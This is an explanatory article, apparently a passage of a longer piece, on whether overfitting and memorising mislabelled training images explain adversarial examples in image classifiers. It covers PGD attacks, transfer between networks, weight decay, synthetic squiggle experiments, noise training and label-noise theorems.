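# Do overfitting and memorisation explain adversarial examples, and does training with noise protect against them?

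## What is an adversarial example, and what is memorisation?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda". Most current ones are neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it.

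The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that Google's GoogLeNet network labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network's confidence was 57.7% for "panda" on the original and 99.3% for "gibbon" on the altered copy, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). People see the same panda in both. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is so small that saving the picture as a standard 8-bit PNG file would erase it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found such images and coined the name "adversarial examples" a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

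Researchers have asked why such attacks work on accurate models. The network may have overfitted or memorised its training pictures, or it may have learned patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse (non-robust features). Researchers have also asked whether training a model on pictures with random noise added, or on rotated or otherwise altered ones, protects it from someone who picks the change deliberately.

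Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets. ImageNet, the source of the panda, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 input values per image.

### Budgets and targets

Write $x$ for the original picture, as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. Without some limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and the two common ways of measuring it are

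$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon .$$

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the total length of the change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses the usual ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, meaning 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

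A numerical limit on perturbation size is meaningful only if the measure and the pixel scale are known. The same number allows very different changes under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker limited to that ℓ2 length could instead turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids.

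Budgets are meant to ensure that a person would still give the image its original label, a condition that is hard to define formally. The change can still be visible. An ℓ∞ change of 0.25 to an MNIST digit is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read such digits without difficulty. If each pixel may change by more than 0.5, however, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that no classifier could then be expected to label the images correctly.

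Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label; on ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, it may succeed by turning one terrier into another. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. Both work through the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the number that training tries to make small: it is low when a network with weights $\theta$ gives high probability to label $y$ for picture $x$, and high otherwise. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two kinds of attack side by side. In the untargeted case the attacker raises the loss for the true label $y$. In the targeted case the attacker lowers the loss for the target $t$:

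$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, t), \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The target label can be unrelated to the picture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) shows one photograph of a banana that a standard network, ResNet-50, labels as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which perturbation is added. Each perturbation has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. In *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023), a stock software demonstration made a network label a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly, and the only significant edit to the demonstration was replacing the words "great white shark" with "cabbage butterfly".

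Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the target label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce it. They used this method to make a network classify a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Their version measures the distance to the nearest misclassified input, while most later papers report the fixed-budget version, which measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given distance.

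### How projected gradient descent finds one

The panda attack took a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss and how steeply, kept only the direction, and moved every value by $\varepsilon$ that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and checks the slope again after each:

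$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The attacker first computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at the current picture, using the same method that training uses for the weights. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so under ℓ∞ every pixel value moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back inside the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and attackers usually clip to the valid pixel range as well. For ℓ2, the attacker instead steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it and replaces $y$ with the target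 $t$.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. They started each attack from a random point inside the budget. Seven steps can move a pixel value by up to 14, so from most starting points it can reach the edge of the budget, and the projection is needed to stop it from going further.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that PGD is close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone.

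PGD in this form needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attacker who lacks them can run the attack on a different model and hope for transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transfer across models that may differ in both architecture and training data. Szegedy and colleagues described transfer in the same paper that named adversarial examples, including transfer between two networks with no training images in common.

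### Accuracy, with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ widely for a network trained in the usual way. One such MNIST model, trained by Mądry and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 99.2% but a robust accuracy of 6.4% under a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

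Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as correct only if no allowed perturbation could change the model's answer. Nobody can try every perturbation of an image's 3,072 values, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

The same notation describes how to train against an attacker. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(\theta, x, y)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pictures and their labels. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the average:

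$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation with the weights fixed, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. For each batch of training pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the pictures with their attacked versions while keeping the true labels, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on them. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs fresh attacks. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the exact inner maximum also lowers the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used one-step attacks and an objective that gave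 equal weight to clean and attacked pictures.

Noise augmentation keeps the same outer problem and replaces the attacker with chance:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \text{noise}}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to a picture each time it comes up in training and keeps its label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of noise, one that moved every pixel value up or down at random by exactly $\varepsilon$ and one that drew each change uniformly from between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise, in which large changes are rare but have no fixed limit, is another common choice. The training objective differs from that of adversarial training only in averaging the loss over possible changes instead of taking the maximum. Noise augmentation happens only during training, unlike randomised smoothing, which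 takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input at test time.

### Overfitting, interpolation and memorisation

People often use these three words interchangeably, and the question of what causes adversarial examples is hard to follow if they run together.

A model overfits when it fits its training sample in ways that do not carry over to new data. The usual sign of this is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The gap is an imperfect sign, because it can widen while test accuracy is still rising.

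A model interpolates when it gives every training example the label it has in the training set, including any labels that are wrong. Such a model can still have high clean accuracy, although textbooks long treated interpolation as a sign that a model had learned little beyond its training sample. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Google's Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and 89.05% of the test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

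A network can also interpolate without learning anything useful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones, the same architecture again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set. With true labels, and likewise no random cropping or penalty on large weights, it scored 85.75% on the test set, so perfect training accuracy does not distinguish the two networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why the random-label network could not be expected to do better. With $k$ classes and no relation between pictures and labels, the expected accuracy is $1/k$.

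Memorisation is about single examples. A model has memorised a training example if it predicts the label correctly only because that example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a formula. Write $f_S$ for a model trained on the whole training set $S$, and $f_{-i}$ for one trained in the same way on $S$ without its $i$-th example, the picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The memorisation score of that example is

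$$m_i = P\big(f_S(x_i) = y_i\big) - P\big(f_{-i}(x_i) = y_i\big).$$

The first term is the probability that a model labels the example correctly after training on the full training set, and the second is the same probability when that example is left out. These are probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights. Suppose that every network trained with a certain odd photograph of a cat labels it "cat", but only 30% of those trained without it do. The score is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and Feldman would call the label memorised, since he suggests a threshold such as 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the training set. The definition concerns only labels, so a high score does not imply that anyone could recover the picture from the weights.

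Feldman also showed that the mean memorisation score, averaged over possible training sets, equals the expected generalisation gap. Applied loosely to the two CIFAR-10 networks above, this gives a mean score of about 0.11 with true labels and about 0.90 with random labels, so the network trained on random labels memorises far more, even though both interpolate.

Measuring the score directly requires retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training images had a score of 0.3 or more.

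When Feldman and Zhang removed those images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 when a random set of the same size was removed. Feldman explains this by the long tail of rare cases in picture collections. A bird species photographed from an unusual angle, for example, may appear once in the training set and once or twice in the test set, and memorising the training example helps the model classify the similar test images. But a rare, useful example that appears only once can't be distinguished from an outlier or a mislabelled picture, so an algorithm that fits the useful examples will fit the others too.

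The high-scoring ImageNet pictures were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the research doesn't distinguish between the two, although a network that has learned an unusual cat may have quite different weaknesses from one that has learned to call a particular cat a dog.

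## Why was overfitting suspected first?

A network that classifies new photographs well but fails on almost identical copies seems to have fitted its training sample too closely. A year after the discovery, Goodfellow and colleagues listed the existing proposed explanations. These were that deep networks were too non-linear, and perhaps that their training involved too little averaging over models and too little regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its sample too closely).

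It was reasonable to suspect overfitting because training data covers so little of the input space. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the training set has only 50,000 such points. Ordinary training rewards the right answer at those points and doesn't directly constrain the answers anywhere else. Networks can fit even random labels, so they are flexible enough to give almost any answer between the training points. The decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the network's answer changes, might bend to include a few odd training pictures and so pass very close to ordinary ones. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial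 example, and a network could have high accuracy on clean images even if there were a wrong answer very close to every one of them.

One bad training example can be enough, even for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, imagine images described by just two numbers. The classes differ clearly in the first number, and the second hardly varies. A boundary at right angles to the first direction keeps every image at a good distance. Now add one noisy image on the wrong side. The classifier can get it right by tilting the boundary until it runs almost along the data. It still classifies the other images correctly, but a tiny step now carries any of them across. With two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training images to the boundary is

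$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the average images of the two classes and $\theta$ is the angle of tilt. The distance is greatest with no tilt and shrinks to nothing as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees.

If adversarial examples result from chance features of the training data, networks with different starting weights or different training images should have different weak spots. An image altered to fool one network should rarely fool another, and when it does, there is no particular reason to expect both to give it the same wrong label. Regularisation should help, because it stops a model from fitting its decision boundary to individual examples. More training data should also help, because it fills the gaps between examples.

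### Adversarial examples transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested the first of these predictions by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, while B had more units. For each network, they found the smallest change to each test image that made the network misclassify it, then tested the other two networks on the altered images. These changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). They then repeated the test with the changes scaled up to 0.1. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified.

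| Test images | Network A (first half) | Network B (first half) | Network C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
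| Change for C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The results for the smallest changes fit the overfitting hypothesis fairly well, but the stretched changes are a better test of it. Networks trained on the other half misclassified only 5.1% to 8.2% of the images with the smallest changes, compared with about 2% of unaltered images. The smallest successful change moves an image only just across one network's boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. The stretched changes raised the error across halves to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size left it below 3%. So networks with no training images in common were vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions.

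Transfer between architectures was also uneven. The smallest changes that fooled a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, but the rate in the other direction was only 6.6%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model", which allows that overfitting may be part of the cause.

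Networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep "maxout" network (each of its units outputs the largest of several weighted sums) on MNIST and gave the altered digits to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers also trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and combined their predictions, which should cancel out the quirks of any single network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the group's error rate was still 91.1% when the attack was designed against the whole group, and 87.9% when it was designed against only one member.

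Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, though. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large comparison in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the adversarial directions around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. They also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur.

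### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the trouble was the opposite of wild flexibility. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign (or against it, to lower the score):

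$$w \cdot (x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) = w \cdot x + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = w \cdot x + \varepsilon m n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel value stays within $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. Suppose a two-class model for CIFAR-sized images has weights of average size 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score then shifts by about 4.8, enough to reduce the model's confidence in the right class from 99% to 44%.

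A linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25. Its boundary is flat, so it cannot contain pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a digit along the attack direction through a maxout network and found that the wrong answers filled wide, unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to rational numbers. If networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights from similar samples, a change that causes errors in one will also cause errors in another, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. They accepted that this did not explain all the errors that transfer.

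The linear account also has problems. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) repeats Tanay and Griffin's objection that ordinary scores also grow with the number of pixels, so a larger image does not by itself give the attacker an advantage. A linear classifier can resist small changes well if its boundary is not tilted, so linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. Many real networks consist of many exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. This rules out the literal assumption that the network is linear over the distance an attack covers. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that small changes add up, because a function made of many linear pieces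 can still rise fairly steadily in one direction.

### Different networks may overfit in the same way

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against the overfitting explanation only if different networks overfit differently. Galloway and colleagues argue that researchers had wrongly treated overfitting as a random effect, and that networks with far more weights than they need may well overfit in the same way when trained by the same procedure on the same dataset.

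This is a good explanation of transfer between networks that share a training set, but it is harder to apply to networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. If two networks learn the same pattern from samples with no image in common, that pattern carries over to new data, and fitting it is not overfitting in the usual sense. It may even be a feature that predicts the label. The networks could still extrapolate in the same way into regions where neither sample has any images, and Galloway and colleagues describe large areas of "unexplored" space that training images never reach. If that is the cause, collecting more images of the same kind may not help.

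### The dispute over weight decay

Weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. L1 decay penalises the sum of their absolute values, and L2 decay the sum of their squares. Goodfellow and colleagues tried L1 decay on the first layer of maxout networks for MNIST. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training error stayed above 5%, while smaller coefficients allowed normal training but gave no regularisation benefit. They did not report these networks' error rate on adversarial examples.

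Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, complain that this amounts to a single data point. They went back to the linear model for 3s and 7s, started its weights from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and trained it with L2 decay. Error under the same attack fell from 99% to 59%, while error on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. An error of 59% is still worse than guessing, although they point out that some of the altered digits are ambiguous to people too. A very strong L1 penalty reduced error under attack to 25%, but they doubt that this model would resist other kinds of attack.

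Tanay and Griffin explain why weight decay should help a linear model. An image's score is its distance from the boundary times the length of the weight vector, $s(x) = \|w\|\,d(x)$. When the weights are large, images on the correct side produce almost no loss, so training concentrates on the few misclassified images and tilts the boundary to fit them. When decay keeps the weights small, every image contributes to the loss, and training pushes the boundary away from both classes. The 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues fit this explanation. As decay increased on linear MNIST classifiers, the average change needed to cause a misclassification rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

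The benefit of weight decay is clearest in small neural networks. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, an early and simple image network, on MNIST with weak and strong L2 weight decay. Strong decay lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also meant that attackers needed larger changes to fool the network, and those changes made more sense to people. Tanay and Griffin found that decay helped less as models became more non-linear.

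On CIFAR-10, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa combined strong L2 decay with adversarial training in a small three-layer network. It had 56% clean accuracy and kept about 40% under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, but this result does not separate the effects of decay and adversarial training. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor provide a more useful comparison because they trained a small network against PGD both with and without decay. Decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of robust accuracy for budgets below 16/255.

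Galloway, Taylor and Moussa also tried to regularise ImageNet networks by storing their weights and internal values with fewer bits. Under a one-step attack of two brightness levels, all versions had error rates between 96.8% and 97.9%. The networks with the fewest bits also misclassified 59.6% of clean images, compared with 38.8% at full precision. So the prediction that regularisation reduces errors under attack holds for linear models and, to a lesser extent, for small networks, but it failed in this ImageNet test.

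### Training on practically unlimited data

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested the prediction about more data on a task with an unlimited supply of generated images. Each image in the paper's Squiggles dataset shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version the paper analyses most closely, a program uses 1,200 random numbers to combine 300 waves into a curve, which it draws as a picture of 60 by 60 pixels. The program works out from the curve's coordinates whether it crosses itself, so the labels are always correct.

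They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on about 66 million of these pictures, showing it each one only once. This was about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set. The network classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The task required a lot of data, since the same network reached only 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 pictures and 97.95% with about two million.

Because the program can compute the true label of any curve, Kindermans and Staats could also measure how difficult each picture was. They moved the 1,200 numbers in a direction likely to change the true label and recorded the smallest move that did so. The smallest move they tried changed the true label of about 6% of ordinary pictures and 53% of the pictures that the network had misclassified. The network's ordinary test errors were often on pictures that a small move would have given a different true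 label, with crossings that people also find hard to spot.

Adversarial errors followed a different pattern. A PGD attack on the pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. That budget allows a change of only 0.0025 per pixel if spread evenly, and the altered pictures look almost the same as the originals. The attack worked about as well on pictures far from the true boundary, such as curves with a big, obvious loop, as on those near it. Neither a shortage of training images nor wrong labels can explain these errors.

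The program can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible 60-by-60 pictures. Researchers call this set the data manifold and think of it as a thin surface within the space of all pictures. Kindermans and Staats restricted the attack to that surface by letting it alter the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. Every attacked picture was then a genuine squiggle, and the program recomputed its true label. They tried nine attack sizes, and the most damaging one produced an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 87.1% under the pixel attack. The sizes of the two attacks are measured in different units, so the comparison relies on having searched a wide range of sizes. Larger attacks on the numbers did less damage because they often made the curve easier to classify. The pictures that were still misclassified tended to be closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as ordinary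 test errors.

Training with Gaussian noise on the pixels had a similar effect. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 and a typical ℓ2 length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack budget, so attacked pictures fell well inside the region that training covered. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors lay about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

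This experiment does not rule out one part of the overfitting hypothesis, that a network can behave arbitrarily where it has no training examples. But the program does not produce pictures like the ones on which the attacks succeeded, so a larger sample of squiggles would never have covered those regions, although noise did.

A synthetic task can show that adversarial examples do not require overfitting to a finite sample, but not how much overfitting contributes when a network makes many passes over 50,000 photographs, some of them mislabelled. The manifold result is also hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural images ends, and lenses and file compression add small distortions. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training gave much less protection when other researchers tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They expected networks trained on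 a larger, cleaner version of ImageNet to still have adversarial examples.

Even on squiggles, training with noise gave less protection when the pictures were larger. An ℓ2 budget of 0.30 at 120 by 120 pixels allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 does at the lower resolution. Under these matched attacks, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52% on the larger pictures, compared with 92.84% on the smaller ones.

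## Does memorising wrong labels make a model vulnerable?

The squiggles that Kindermans and Staats generated all had correct labels. Real image collections contain some wrong labels, and a network that trains for long enough usually fits those too. Suppose a dataset includes a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A network that fits its training set perfectly will classify that photograph as a dog. If another cat photograph is close enough to it in pixel space, an attacker can change the second photograph into the first and cause a misclassification, even if the network classifies every other cat photograph correctly.

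Accuracy on clean images may not show whether memorising wrong labels has made a model vulnerable. A new photograph will almost never match a mislabelled one exactly, so a network can fit many wrong labels and still do well on a test set. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) asked whether such overfitting is still harmless when someone attacks the model.

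### A guarantee that covers every kind of model

Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every model that fits the wrong labels is vulnerable. Imagine that the inputs fall into clusters, and draw $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ around them. Together the balls contain at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs. Each ball contains at least $c_2/N$ of them, and all the inputs in a ball have the same true label. The training set consists of $m$ random examples, and each label has an independent probability $\eta$ of being wrong. Suppose that

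$$m \;\ge\; \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ against an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$. Adversarial error is the share of inputs on which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer.

The proof is short. A random training example has a probability of at least $c_2\eta/N$ of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The probability that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most

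$$\Big(1-\frac{c_2\eta}{N}\Big)^m \le \exp\Big(-\frac{c_2\eta\, m}{N}\Big) \le \frac{\delta}{N},$$

where the last step uses the condition on $m$. Adding this up over the $N$ balls gives a probability of at most $\delta$ that any ball lacks a mislabelled example. Otherwise every ball contains a point where the classifier gives the wrong answer, because it has fitted the wrong label there. Two points in a ball of radius $\rho$ are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball to that point.

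Suppose the data form 100 equally likely clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, with 5% label noise and a required confidence of 95%. Here $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, and the formula gives $2{,}000 \times \ln 2{,}000$, or about 15,200 training examples. An average cluster then receives 152 examples, of which seven or eight have wrong labels. The chance that a particular cluster has no wrong labels is about 1 in 2,000, so the chance that this happens in at least one of the 100 clusters is about 5%. With that many examples, an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can fool any interpolating model on every input. The guarantee would require about 76,000 examples if only 1% of the labels were wrong, and about 2.4 million with 10,000 clusters and 5% noise.

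The guarantee holds for any type of model, because the adversarial example is the mislabelled training picture itself. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Its clean accuracy would be practically perfect, yet in the example above an attacker could fool it on every input. The attacker would have to hit one of those exact points, though, and PGD couldn't use the gradient to find one, because the classifier's output is constant all around them. The theorem shows that adversarial examples exist, but they could still be very hard to find.

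### Adding wrong labels to MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether attacks find such points in practice. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a handwritten 1, flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They then attacked it with 400 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of 64/255.

With little pixel noise, all the examples of a digit were nearly identical, so the network could not tell the mislabelled ones apart or memorise them. It made many training errors, but its error was low on test pictures and under attack. With more pixel noise, each example had enough distinct detail for the network to memorise its label. Training error then fell to zero, and error under attack rose faster than test error. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise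 rates at which error under attack jumped. All of these training sets contained wrong labels, so the damage seems to come from fitting them.

The location of the adversarial examples also fits the theorem. Sanyal and colleagues projected the activity of the network's last hidden layer onto two dimensions and found that most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. For instance, 0s that the attack made the network classify as 1s lay next to 0s mislabelled as 1s in the training data. The network also took longer to fit the wrong labels than the right ones. After 20 iterations, it already separated the correctly labelled digits well. It had fitted all the wrong labels by iteration 160, and it then had far more adversarial examples than at iteration 20. This may explain why stopping training early can make a network more robust.

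They repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset with a convolutional network, giving random labels to a growing share of the training images. Error under a 20-step PGD attack rose sharply as label noise increased, while test error grew much more slowly.

### What adversarially trained networks leave unfitted

If memorising wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, a network trained to resist attacks should fail to fit some of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, then trained one network normally and another adversarially, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The normally trained network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

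Almost all of the adversarially trained network's training errors were on mislabelled images, but it still fitted most of the wrong labels. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, 9,000 had random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong, since a tenth would be right by chance. On that assumption, the network failed to fit only about one in eight wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues therefore claim only that robust training avoids memorising some of the label noise.

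They also found wrong labels already in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fitted these labels, but networks trained adversarially or with TRADES, a related method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, did not. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with random labels, because the researchers found these labels by looking through the robust networks' training errors, so they would have missed any wrong labels that those networks had fitted.

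Robust networks also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Feldman's argument predicts this, since a training algorithm can't distinguish a rare cat from a mislabelled one. Sanyal and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 training images that an ordinary network classified correctly but an adversarially trained one did not. These images had higher memorisation scores than their classes as a whole. Many of the test images that the robust network misclassified also resembled a training image it had misclassified. For each misclassified test image, the researchers searched the ten most influential misclassified training images for one that looked similar. They found pairs that were almost identical and unlike the rest of the training set, and the ordinary network had classified both images in each pair correctly.

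Sanyal and colleagues illustrated the trade-off in two dimensions by training networks to predict the colour of circles of different sizes from points inside them. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training did not fit the smallest circles but kept a wide margin around the larger ones. This trade-off may help explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy. In a series of ResNet-50 networks, ordinary training gave 99.98% clean training accuracy and 95.25% clean test accuracy, while adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 gave 86.03% and 81.62%.

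### The guarantee needs far more data than image datasets have

Real images may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) measured distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that images from different classes are not much further apart than images from the same class. A ball large enough to hold a useful share of the images would therefore probably contain more than one class.

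They proved a version that needs neither clusters nor single-class balls. Choose any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the inputs, and let $N$ now be the number of balls of radius $\rho$ needed to cover it. If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$ at a budget of $2\rho$.

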